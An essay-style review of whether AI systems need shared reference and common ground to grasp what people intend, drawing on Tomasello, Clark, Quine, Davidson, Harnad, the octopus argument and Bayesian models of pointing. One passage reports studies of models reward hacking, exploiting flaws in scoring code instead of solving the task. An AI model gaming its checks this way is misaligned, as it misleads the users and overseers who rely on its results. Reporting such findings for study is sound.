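# Whether AI systems need shared reference to understand what humans intend

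## What shared reference is and three ways it might be needed

Two parties have shared reference when they have the same thing in mind and each takes the other to have it in mind. People depend on it when they talk, gesture and work together. Philosophers, psychologists and machine learning researchers have not settled whether AI systems also depend on it or can work out what a person intends from human data, context and general knowledge alone.

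Suppose someone points at a set of keys on a shelf. If both people know that the listener has been looking for them, the gesture means something like "there they are". If both know that the person pointing has been looking for them, it means "pass me those". Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski (2007) use this example in *A New Look at Infant Pointing* to show how little a pointing gesture conveys on its own. It directs attention to a place, and the listener has to infer the rest of the meaning from what the two of them have been doing.

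### Which thing, and what for

Two friends are walking and talking about the weather when one stops and points at a bicycle leaning against a tree. The other is baffled, and Tomasello and colleagues distinguish two reasons why. First, she cannot tell what he is pointing at, since the same gesture could indicate the whole bicycle, its seat, its colour or the metal of its frame. Wittgenstein had noted this ambiguity decades earlier. Second, even if she settles on the whole bicycle, she cannot tell why he is showing it to her. It may be the model she has been wanting to buy, he may want her to steal it, or it may belong to her ex-boyfriend, who must then be nearby.

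A communicator's referential intention is to pick out a particular thing, and their social intention is what they want done, known or felt about it. When two people share enough background, the communicator can leave either intention unexpressed. A dentist may hold out an open hand without indicating any instrument, and the assistant supplies the right one. Or the dentist may point at an instrument without stating the request.

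A listener can also get the referential intention right and the social intention wrong. Tomasello and Carpenter (2007), in *Shared intentionality*, interpret apes' behaviour this way in the object-choice task, where a subject must use a gesture to find which of several containers hides a reward. The apes follow a human's point to the correct bucket but don't conclude that the food is inside. Tomasello and Carpenter paraphrase the reaction as "A bucket. So what? Now where's the food?" Primatologists dispute this account of apes, but a machine could fail in the same way. For example, someone might point at a mug and tell a household robot to "sort this out". "This" is a deictic expression, a word whose referent depends on the situation or a gesture, and the robot correctly identifies the mug. It then washes the mug, but the speaker wanted it returned to the neighbour who had left it behind.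 The instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the listener needs to tell which outcome the speaker wants, and identifying the mug does not supply that information. A test that scores only whether a model found the right object therefore doesn't measure whether it understood what the speaker wanted done.

### Knowing something together

Two strangers on a railway platform may both be watching a fox on the tracks without either caring what the other is looking at. If one catches the other's eye and they both grin, they are in joint attention, which means they attend to the fox and are aware that they do so together. Tomasello and Carpenter count a simultaneous experience of one object as joint attention only if the two people also "know together" that they are having it. In Tomasello and colleagues' working sense of the phrase, both people know that they both know.

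That extra layer changes what a gesture can mean. Say the woman on the walk has been thinking about special tyres for her own bicycle, has told nobody, and sees that the bicycle by the tree has those tyres. She will not take her friend to be pointing at the tyres, because he has no way of knowing she is interested in them. Even if he had secretly read about it in her diary, the gesture would not work, because both of them would have to know that he knew.

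Joint attention concerns something that both people are attending to now. Shared reference can also concern something absent, such as the keys that went missing yesterday. For that, people draw on common ground, which is what each person in an exchange takes them both to know or accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) distinguishes common ground from information that two people happen to share. For example, if Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and separately sends Barney the same message, both men have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. If she had written to them jointly, her visit would be common ground between them.

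How much knowing about knowing does this take? On the strictest definition, a proposition p is common ground only if each party has the information that p, each has the information that each has it, and so on without end. The psychologist Herbert Clark, whose work much of this field builds on, does the arithmetic in an encyclopedia article: Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, counts 30 separate statements for two people at just four levels, and over 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists. (In a group of k people, level n adds k^n statements.) Nobody checks those. Clark finds a definition by the philosopher David Lewis more plausible as an account of what goes on in people's heads. It rests common ground on some basis b, such as a spoken agreement to meet at noon, and asks for three things:

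1. Each party has the information that b holds.
2. b indicates to each party that both have that information.
3. b indicates to each party that p.

In the case of the keys, b is the ten minutes the two people have just spent turning over cushions. This version is finite, and it makes the demand on a machine fairly concrete. The machine would need access to the basis, and it would need to grasp what the other party, as well as the machine itself, can learn from it.

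Philosophers still disagree about whether common ground is a structure of mental states, such as beliefs, or of normative states, such as commitments. The choice matters for AI systems because we can check whether a chatbot keeps to what it and a user have agreed without deciding whether it believes anything.

### Signals that an act is communication

Two people are sitting on a park bench. If one leans back because she is tired, bringing a tree into the other's view, he thinks nothing of it. If she leans back and points insistently at the tree, he starts to wonder why. Tomasello and colleagues adapt this example from the theorists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson to illustrate communicative intention. The woman not only directs him to the tree but also wants the two of them to know together that she is doing so. An ostensive cue is a signal, such as eye contact or calling someone's name, that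 marks an act as communication. It prompts pragmatic inference, in which the listener works out what a speaker means by asking why the speaker chose this signal in this situation.

People sometimes take care not to give such a cue. A guest who thinks it rude to ask for more wine may put an empty glass where the host will see it, hoping the host will fill it without realising that the guest put it there for that purpose.

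Understanding a message is therefore a different skill from understanding behaviour. Someone straining to reach a bucket reveals a goal to anyone watching, while someone pointing at the bucket for your benefit is trying to change what you know. Tomasello (2006) argues in *Why Don't Apes Point?* that an observer can understand a goal like reaching the bucket without understanding communicative intentions at all. An AI system that predicts people's actions well may likewise understand their goals but not their communicative intentions.

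### Two meanings of "grounding"

People who discuss AI and meaning use the word "grounding" for two different things, and they often mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

Symbol grounding is the connection between a system's symbols and the things in the world they stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990 by imagining someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines every word using other Chinese words. Conversational grounding is the back-and-forth by which partners establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. Clark gives a recorded example in which Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. Unsure that she heard correctly, she repeats "have a car?" and answers no only after he confirms.

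Conversation can help connect words to the world. In an example from *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), one person points at a flower during a conversation and says that it is a dahlia, and the listener learns a new word tied to something seen. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that speakers whose words already connect to the world still need conversation, because people differ in what they have perceived and know. The same word may connect to the world differently for each of them, so they have to work together to make sure they mean the same thing.

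There is decent evidence that language models can acquire symbol grounding without being trained for it. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, traced it to computations in the models' middle layers, which gather information about the environment to predict the next word. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue on philosophical grounds that even a model trained only on text can have representations that refer to things in the world. Even if they are right, a model whose word "dahlia" connects reliably to dahlias can still fail to check which dahlia the user wants cut.

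### Three questions

The claim that AI systems need shared reference could mean several things, and evidence for one version may be irrelevant to another. The experiments and arguments relate to three questions.

1. Does a learner need shared reference to acquire the ability to understand intentions?
2. Does a listener who already has that ability need shared reference in each exchange?
3. If so, must the two parties build it by interacting, or can a system inherit it from data that people produced?

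Even if people need shared reference to learn to understand intentions, they may not need it in each exchange. Children might need years of joint attention to learn what pointing is for, and then as adults interpret most gestures from context. It is also possible that shared reference is needed in an exchange but not for learning. The woman baffled by the bicycle is a fully competent adult, but she still can't tell what her friend has in mind. In other cases general knowledge is enough. If a stranger beside a locked car pats his pockets and then points at some keys on the ground, anyone can guess what he wants. Whether a single exchange requires shared reference therefore depends largely on how often such guesses succeed and whether the listener can tell when one is likely to fail.

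Clark's division of common ground into two kinds helps clarify inheritance. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, so two paediatricians who have never met can assume a great deal about each other, as can two speakers of English. Personal common ground comes from experiences particular people have shared. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has plausibly absorbed much of the communal kind, but no training set records which keys you and your flatmate were looking for this morning.

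Clark is doubtful even about the communal kind, because chatbots have no hometowns or professions. A nuclear physicist talking to one will wonder whether it can discuss leptons as a colleague would. That example seems weaker now, because current models can discuss leptons. The physicist lacks only the confidence that they can, and would gain it from a few minutes of conversation. A different worry is that a model trained on other people's conversations has learned as an overhearer. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), a study of models that take in both images and text, stresses that an overhearer, unlike the participants in a conversation, cannot establish meaning with the speaker.

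AI assistants that remember past conversations are a harder case because they do have a history with the user. In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such assistants can tell an agreement from a mere suggestion. In their example, the assistant proposes declining all future cold sales pitches, and the user either accepts or moves on without responding to the idea. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the proposal, and otherwise ask. Across four models and several memory systems, the best combination got both versions right in 23% of matched pairs. Giving the models the full conversation history did not help much, with scores between 3% and 14%. All four were small, fast models, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems. Still, the models with the full history had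 the information they needed. They failed to act on its status, which is also what distinguishes Betty's joint email from her two separate ones.

### Understanding an intention and adopting it

Understanding an intention means correctly representing what someone wants, which is different from adopting it as one's own goal. A pickpocket, for example, understands that you want to keep your wallet but takes it anyway. AI systems can also understand an intention without adopting it. METR, which evaluates AI models, documents systems in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that exploited flaws in the scoring code instead of solving the problem, although when asked they could often recognise that the user had not wanted this. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that every frontier model they tested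 sometimes scored well by taking actions that its developers or users had not intended.

Shared reference bears on whether a system understands what a person means, which is separate from whether it cares what the person wants. A system could know exactly which mug a person wants washed and be indifferent to the request, or it could want to help and wash the wrong mug because it misunderstood which one the person meant. Researchers cannot always distinguish indifference from misunderstanding if they record only what a model did, so it helps to also ask the model what it thought the person meant.

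Value learning nonetheless requires understanding. It means having an AI system infer what people value from their behaviour, words or feedback. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for the reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that best explains an agent's observed behaviour. The hope that computers could work out what people intend is an old one. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), a command on Symbolics Lisp computers that tried to guess what the user had meant to type and was right surprisingly often.

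Behaviour and feedback, however, are always about something, and the learner has to identify it. A user who gives a thumbs-up to a medical answer may be approving its accuracy, its brevity or its gentle tone, just as someone pointing at a bicycle may mean its frame or its colour. If the user meant the accuracy but the system concludes that it was the tone, further approval of answers that are both accurate and gentle will not reveal the mistake. If each exchange needs its own shared reference, a value learner has to find out case by case what the person was responding to. But if human data can supply shared reference, a model trained on enough of that data may already be able to work this out.

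## Philosophical arguments about words, objects and intentions

Several twentieth-century philosophers argued that any signal, including a word, could refer to many different things, just as a pointing finger could. If they were right, something other than the signal must determine what it refers to. They and their successors have proposed the surrounding practice, shared concepts, a causal history and the presence of a second creature. A model trained on human writing may have some of these and lack others. Some of the arguments concern reference, while others concern knowing what a person wants, and a system could be capable of one without the other.

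### Pointing at a colour

Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), asks the reader to point at a piece of paper, then at its shape, then at its colour. The hand makes the same gesture each time. Someone pointing at the shape might trace the outline with their eyes, but a person could do that and still mean something else. So neither the gesture nor any experience that goes with it fixes what the person is pointing at. Wittgenstein concludes that what they are pointing at depends on the circumstances, including what happened before and after.

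Teaching words raises the same difficulty. If an adult points at two nuts and says "two," a pupil may think "two" is the name of that pair of nuts. Adding that two is a number helps only if the pupil already knows how people use number words.

The pupil therefore needs to know a practice, but the argument does not establish that the pupil must have taken part in it. Wittgenstein did think that children learn their first words through training by adults. A language model has instead read many records of people counting things, and the argument about pointing does not show that such records are insufficient. What a listener needs to know in a single exchange depends on the setting. In a paint shop, a shop assistant can tell from the setting alone that a customer pointing at a vase means its colour. In the customer's living room, the assistant would have to know what the two of them had been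 discussing.

### Rabbits and their parts

W. V. O. Quine gave the problem its best-known form in 1960. A linguist studying an unknown language sees a speaker point towards a rabbit and hears "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the word could also mean a brief stage in a rabbit's life, or a part still attached to a rabbit. Quine's argument for the inscrutability of reference, as he called it, goes like this:

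1. The only evidence for what a word refers to is how speakers behave in observable situations.
2. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit stages and attached rabbit parts, so all three translations fit the behaviour equally well.
3. The evidence therefore leaves open which of them the word refers to.

Asking questions does not help. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but the phrase she translates as "is the same as" might mean "belongs to the same rabbit as".

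Quine's argument therefore does little to support the case for interaction. If it is right, even twenty years of living with the speakers would not settle what their words refer to. Quine accepted that the same holds between neighbours who share a language, so the argument identifies nothing that people have and machines lack. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) instead emphasise that using the same words does not guarantee the same meaning. They want developers to give AI systems a conceptual structure like ours before trying to align values. They suggest that people can trust a companion's use of "apple" because both have had similar experiences, and that conversation then improves the match between their concepts. Finding out whether models already have such concepts requires experiments.

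The ambiguities an assistant faces are also easier to resolve than Quine's. Whether "rabbit" refers to a rabbit or to its parts makes no difference to someone feeding one, because feeding the rabbit feeds its parts too. But an assistant told to "deal with the rabbit" needs to know which rabbit the speaker means, and whether to feed it or cook it. The speaker will behave differently depending on what they meant, so evidence can settle the question.

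### Two creatures and a table

Donald Davidson, who built on Quine's work, asked what makes a thought about one of its causes and not another. When a child says "table" on seeing a table, the cause could be the table, the light it reflects or the stimulation of the child's nerves. From the 1980s onwards he developed an answer called triangulation:

1. A creature's response to an object is also a response to everything on the causal path between them.
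2. Nothing in one creature's responses singles out the object from the rest of that path.
3. If a second creature responds to the same object, and each also responds to the other's reactions, the object is where their two causal paths meet.
4. Thought about objects therefore requires creatures that interact with each other and with a common cause.

Davidson considered the triangle necessary for thought but not sufficient, because thought also requires language. He also used the triangle to explain how a creature can grasp that it might be wrong, which it can do when the other creature doesn't react as it expected.

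Of these three arguments, only Davidson's concludes that interaction is needed, and his triangle looks a lot like joint attention. The weak point of his argument is step 2. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that a perceptual system can track an object's size and shape while the light reaching the eye changes, which already separates the object from the light. Theories that explain representation by natural selection give another answer that doesn't involve a second creature. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that, on these theories, certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because they evolved to detect them.

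Even if step 2 holds, Davidson's argument is about how a creature first comes to have thoughts about objects. A person who has grown up among others can read a stranger's letter without forming a new triangle. The argument would rule out a mind that had always been alone, but it doesn't establish how much history an assistant must share with each user.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad applied his dictionary argument to machines. A symbolic AI system manipulates symbols by their shapes alone, so it can only connect symbols to other symbols. Harnad concludes that any meaning the symbols have must come from human readers and is "parasitic" on them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* illustrates the worry with the word "red". University students struggle to define it, although small children identify red things easily, because people learn the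 word from the things that others call red.

Harnad's remedy was to tie basic symbols to sensory representations, including representations of the stable features a perceiver uses to sort things into categories. Other words could then build on those symbols, so someone who knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. Harnad required only a link between symbols and the world, which a robot with good sensors could form without a partner.

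Emily Bender and Alexander Koller went further in 2020. In their story, two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of the castaways itself. It has never seen the things they discuss. The argument behind the story is short:

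1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic forms and something outside language, in particular what speakers intend to communicate.
2. The octopus, like a model trained only on text, observes only the forms.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by observing only one side of it.
4. The octopus therefore cannot learn what the messages mean.

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would give itself away when a castaway asked, say, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their retelling the castaways may never notice that the octopus is the one replying. The intuition that its messages mean nothing remains, but without the practical failure that was supposed to support it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a 2022 survey of people working on language technology found them split roughly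 evenly over whether training on text alone could give a model any real understanding of language.

While it listens, the octopus has no contact with coconuts and no way of "hypothesizing and testing" what the castaways intend, which Bender and Koller consider essential. Only the second limitation concerns interaction, and the octopus overcomes it by cutting the cable, because it can then ask a castaway what he means. A deployed chatbot can also ask its users what they mean, so this part of the argument applies more to learning from other people's conversations than to taking part in one. The octopus still can't see which coconut the castaway is looking at, but neither could the person on the other island.

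### Borrowing reference from a community

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) deny that text is mere form. They rely on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Suppose ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke texts the same sentence to someone after reading it in a very short article. The ants have said nothing. Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete, so Luke has said something false about Peano, even though he knows nothing else about Peano and could not tell the two men apart.

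Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word "Peano" is connected to the man by the word's history, which leads back through a community of speakers to Peano himself, and that knowledge of Peano cannot make this connection. A model's training text has the same history, so if the model belongs to the community, its word "Peano" also refers to Peano. They leave open whether it does belong, but they imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to communicate through a text screen. They expect most people would say that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a similar argument by Koch (2025), who holds that models inherit reference from their training data at least for proper names and some other terms.

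Inherited reference would do little to help a model understand intentions. Luke can refer to Peano without being able to recognise him, but a robot that referred to your mug in the same way could not fetch it. Mandelkern and Linzen also set aside the question of what speakers, rather than their words, refer to. Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, illustrated the difference with two people who see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and remark that Jones is raking leaves. The name refers to Jones, but they are watching Smith. A history of use helps even less with a word like "this". From that history, a listener can learn to look for something the speaker is indicating, but not which thing it is.

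### Whose intentions settle the meaning

Kripke held that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention can't require much, since young children manage it, but they are unsure whether models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models don't. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the speaker's intention settles which. They argue that all language depends on intentions in this way, because any string of sounds could have meant something else. If meaning always requires such intentions and models have none, what models write has no meaning of its own, although readers can learn a lot by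 pretending it does.

As part of their case for the claim about models, they say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever meaning the word has. This is true only of the vector the model starts with. Later layers mix in information from the preceding words, so "bat" after a sentence about cricket ends up with a different vector from "bat" after a sentence about caves. Their other reasons, such as their point that training rewards a model only for predicting text, do not depend on this mistake.

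Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, their conclusion is about the model's words. When a person writes to a model, the person has intentions, and the model's job is to infer them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that human listeners infer intentions from the earlier conversation, the topic and general knowledge, and a model can use all of these. For example, most people who read "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" will assume that Maya had the glasses on. A reader who knows that Sita needs her red glasses to see that far will probably assume that Sita did.

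Another of their examples gives some support to shared reference. In Toronto a boot is something you wear, so a speaker there cannot say "There is something in the boot" and mean the storage space of a car, because she has no reason to think her listeners could work that out. The same limit applied to the woman whose friend did not know about her interest in bicycle tyres. What a speaker can mean depends on what she expects her audience to know, so a listener who can estimate those expectations has an advantage over one who knows only the facts.

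### Links that training selects

Coelho Mollo and Millière also reject the octopus argument, but they look for the connection inside the model. They set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something:

- The state carries information about the thing, possibly through a long chain of causes.
- Evolution, learning or training preserved the state because carrying that information was useful.

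Text can satisfy the first condition because people write about the world they live in. Most people know of enriched uranium only through others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a model using human judgements of its answers. If the judges reward accuracy, training favours internal states that track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough in narrow domains. Researchers trained Othello-GPT only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, and the model developed internal states that recorded which squares were "mine", "yours" or empty. When the researchers flipped one of these states, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

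Critics of Coelho Mollo and Millière object to different parts of their argument. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, considers the grounding problem unsolved but accepts that the relevant kind of grounding is a direct connection to things in the world. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) contends that a model learns only that people say "Paris is the capital of France", and that human readers supply the link to Paris. That would be less of a handicap for inferring intentions, since much of the evidence for what people want is what they say and when they say it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière never claim that it is such evidence.

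Their argument from fine-tuning extends to what people want, because developers also reward helpfulness, and an answer is helpful only if it serves the user's goals. Training could therefore favour states that track those goals. But training favours whatever answers judges approve of, and a judge reading someone else's conversation may approve of an answer that was no use to the user. If the argument is right, a model could represent a user's goals without ever having interacted with that user. How accurately it does so depends on who gave the feedback and what they could see.

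### Meaning as a network of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill replied to the sceptics in 2022 that meaning may not need reference. On their conceptual-role view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives a prime number or justice, and a learner can pick up the relations that matter for such words from text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the description of language models as "stochastic parrots" depends on a referential view of meaning, so it has no force for anyone who rejects that view. But the paper also expresses doubt that models process language in the way conceptual-role theories describe.

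Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that relations among words fit too many things to settle what the words mean. For example, the rules for the word "and" have the same structure as an electrical switch that turns on only when both of its inputs are on. They also imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model would learn exactly the same weights from them, so the weights cannot settle what the words mean. An externalist can accept this, because on that view reference comes from the texts' history. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) proposes combining the two ideas by requiring both the right patterns among words and the right causes behind those patterns.

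A network of concepts may be very useful for working out what people want in general. A system that connects mugs with coffee, washing and breakage can guess what someone might want done with one. But two identical mugs occupy the same place in the network, so the system cannot use it to determine which one belongs to the neighbour.

### Models that see and act

If "form" means text, a model that takes in images does not learn from form alone, so the octopus argument does not apply to it without changes. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), Harnad argued in 2024 that adding images only replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a "Chinese-image dictionary", because the model encodes the pictures statistically as well. But eyes also turn light into encoded signals, so encoding by itself can't be the problem.

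Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that images are not enough, for a different reason. In an early version of their paper, they imagine a device that records everything people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict the next moment of the recording. The model would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still predict records of other people's contact with the world. They apply the same reasoning to robots. In a system called SayCan, a language model broke instructions into steps and separate software moved the robot. The language model learned nothing from the results, so having a body added nothing to what its words referred to. Newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics learn from images, language and movements together, and, as Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2026, training preserves some of these systems' internal states because those states help the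 robot achieve a physical result. This gives the systems the kind of link that was missing according to Harnad's argument and the octopus argument.

Davidson's argument is also weaker when applied to a robot that can see what a person sees. If both can see a mug and each adjusts to how the other reacts, they have all three corners of his triangle. A text-only model receives only sentences about the mug that the person sees. Wittgenstein's problem remains even for the robot, because when the person points at the mug, the camera picture is the same whether they mean the mug, its colour or the crack in its handle.

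### Shared agency

Two agents can see the same mug and react to each other without doing anything together. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, suggests that AI developers who want human-like systems study how agency evolved. The ancestors of humans had a series of distinct, increasingly complex forms of agency, and humans then formed shared agencies that they coordinate through language. His 2022 book *The Evolution of Agency* describes the sequence, from creatures that simply pursue goals, through mammals that plan and apes that reflect on their decisions, to humans who pursue joint goals and hold each other to them.

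Applied to language models, the argument is that human language coordinates shared agency, which rests on older forms of agency, and that the models learned language without going through any of these forms. They would therefore lack the shared agency that human language serves to coordinate. Unlike Quine's and Harnad's arguments, this one is mainly about what people want from each other, and it calls for interaction. Giving a model a camera or a robot arm would not answer the argument, because the model could still act alone.

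The best reply accepts this history but denies that AI systems must follow the same path. Evolution could build only on existing animals, so each form of agency needed a predecessor, whereas engineers can start from human language and add planning or memory afterwards. Understanding someone's intention also doesn't always require acting with them. A historian, for example, can work out what a long-dead general meant by an ambiguous order. Tomasello could answer that the historian learned how orders work by growing up cooperating with other people. That would explain how she acquired the skill, but it leaves open whether a machine could acquire it from records of people cooperating.

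Tomasello's view is more persuasive about live exchanges. A dentist can hold out an open hand without naming the instrument because the dentist and the assistant both know they are carrying out the procedure together. A historian can take months to interpret an order that the general's own officers had to interpret at once, and nobody will act on her mistakes. A machine in the assistant's place would have to follow the procedure and recognise what the dentist was relying on it to work out. It might do both without being an agent in Tomasello's full sense, but general knowledge of dentistry alone would not be enough.

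## Formal models of how a listener interprets a gesture or a vague request

The dentist's assistant has to infer which instrument to hand over from the dentist's open hand, what she has just seen the dentist do, and what each of them knows about the other. Cognitive scientists and AI researchers have modeled inferences like this as probability calculations. These models show where shared knowledge enters the calculation and how much the answer changes without it.

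### Working backwards from actions to goals

The simplest case is an observer watching someone who isn't trying to communicate. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start with a planner, which takes a goal and works out which actions would reach it cheaply. An observer can run the planner in reverse, using Bayes' rule to get from the actions to the goal:

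P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is how probable the goal was before the person acted. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is how probable these actions would be for someone who had that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each candidate goal, then scales the results to add up to 1. The goal is a latent variable, which means the observer infers it and never sees it directly.

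Suppose a man in a kitchen is equally likely to want tea or toast, and he fills the kettle. He would do that with probability 0.8 if he wanted tea and 0.1 if he wanted toast. Multiplying each by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.05, so the probability that he wants tea is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89.

Real people take detours, but under a model that assumes perfect planning, one wasted step would prove that the person had some other goal. Baker and colleagues therefore assumed that people occasionally choose worse actions, with a parameter β setting how rarely. They showed 16 people animations of "aliens" moving through mazes with three marked goals and paused each animation to ask where the alien was heading. While a path led efficiently towards two goals, people were undecided between them, but a single step past an obstacle could be enough for them to decide. The version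 of the model that best matched their ratings allowed the alien to change goals along the way.

The participants knew the three possible goals in advance. Baker and colleagues stress that the calculation needs strong prior knowledge of people's possible goals, because countless goals fit any short stretch of behaviour. They also assumed that the alien could see the whole maze, so the observer did not have to infer what it knew. Later models drop this assumption. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a form of inverse planning that infers a person's goal and beliefs together. An observer using it could conclude that someone opening an empty fridge wants milk and wrongly believes there is some inside.

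Pointing does not fit this scheme well, because pointing at a bucket does not bring anyone closer to it. Robotics researchers have mostly treated pointing as a geometry problem. *MIGU* (2026) reviews systems that extend a ray or cone from the person's arm, allow for some error in the angle, and look for objects inside it. Some also check which of those objects best matches the person's words. These methods can find the mug, but they do not determine whether to wash it or return it to the neighbour.

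### Why this signal and not another

The rational speech act model treats a signal as something a speaker chose with a listener in mind. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) introduced the first version. For example, a speaker might have to use a single word to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. If she says "blue", both blue objects fit. But she could have said "circle" if she had meant the circle, and that word fits only one object, so she probably means the blue square.

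*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) sets out the reasoning in three layers, which give these numbers for the example:

1. A literal listener only rules out objects that the word doesn't fit. "Blue" leaves each blue object with probability 1/2, and "circle" leaves the circle with probability 1.
2. A speaker chooses words in proportion to how well they would inform the literal listener. For the circle, "circle" scores 1 and "blue" scores 1/2, so she says "blue" a third of the time. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both score 1/2, so she says "blue" half the time.
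3. A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to that speaker. If both objects were equally likely beforehand, the square gets (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 and the circle gets 0.4.

A parameter α controls how strictly the speaker picks the most informative word. The numbers above use α = 1. As α grows, a speaker who means the circle almost never says "blue", so a pragmatic listener who hears "blue" becomes almost certain that the speaker means the square.

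Frank and Goodman asked people to bet on which object a speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at r = 0.99, or 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100. The model needed a prior for each object, which was supposed to capture the common knowledge of speaker and listener. Frank and Goodman had no way to calculate this prior, so they told a separate group that the speaker had used an unknown word and asked them to bet. The part of the model that represents common ground is therefore measured from the assumptions people already have.

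*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) objects to the bottom layer, arguing that a literal listener has no useful role in the philosopher Paul Grice's explanation of how people mean more than they literally say. If someone invites Mary for coffee at six and she replies with neither a yes nor a no, the hearer starts by expecting her reply to answer the question and looks for a meaning that would make it an answer, without ever considering how a purely literal listener would interpret it. The objection is more serious for pointing, since a pointing finger has almost no literal meaning to start from.

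### A toy on the floor

An adult points at a toy. The child has to decide whether this means "tidy it" or "look at it", and before the gesture each is equally likely. Suppose the two of them have been tidying up together and both know it. The adult would then point with probability 0.6 if she wanted the toy tidied, and with probability 0.3 if she wanted the child to look at it. (These don't have to add up to 1, because in either case she might do something else, such as speak.) The calculation is:

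P(tidy | point) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

Now suppose the adult was not there for the tidying. She may want the toy tidied just as much, so the prior stays at 0.5. But she has no reason to expect the child to take a bare pointing gesture as a request to tidy, so if that is what she wants she will probably say so. The 0.6 falls to 0.1:

P(tidy | point) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25

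The toy, the gesture and the child's own recent activity are the same in both cases. A child who reasoned "I've been tidying, so this must be about tidying" would get 0.67 both times and would usually misunderstand the second adult. The listener therefore has to track who shared which experience, as well as its own context. Psychologists have tested whether infants track this in nearly the same situation.

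It also matters that both of them know, as with the secretly read diary. If the adult had watched the tidying through a window without the child noticing, she couldn't count on the gesture to work, so the probability would stay low.

Often the child won't be sure whether the adult took part. If q is the probability that she did, the chance that she would point to mean "tidy" is 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q), which exceeds 0.3 when q is above 0.4. So the child should favour "tidy" once it is more than 40% confident that the adult took part. The probabilities are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but the example shows that a listener can act sensibly on a rough idea of what someone else knows.

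According to Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, formal accounts of how we understand other minds generally take beliefs as given. They argue that to infer what someone believes, an observer has to reconstruct what that person encountered, in what order, from whom, and how credible the source was. The tidying example stipulates who was in the room, but a household robot would have to work that out, perhaps from having heard the door.

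### The hunter and the guide

*Individual vs. Joint Perception* (Jiang, Stacy and colleagues, 2021) models how pointing can help someone even when it shows them nothing new. For example, a young hunter walking through a forest notices a broken stick and thinks nothing of it. When an older hunter points at the same stick, the younger one realises at once that their prey has been there.

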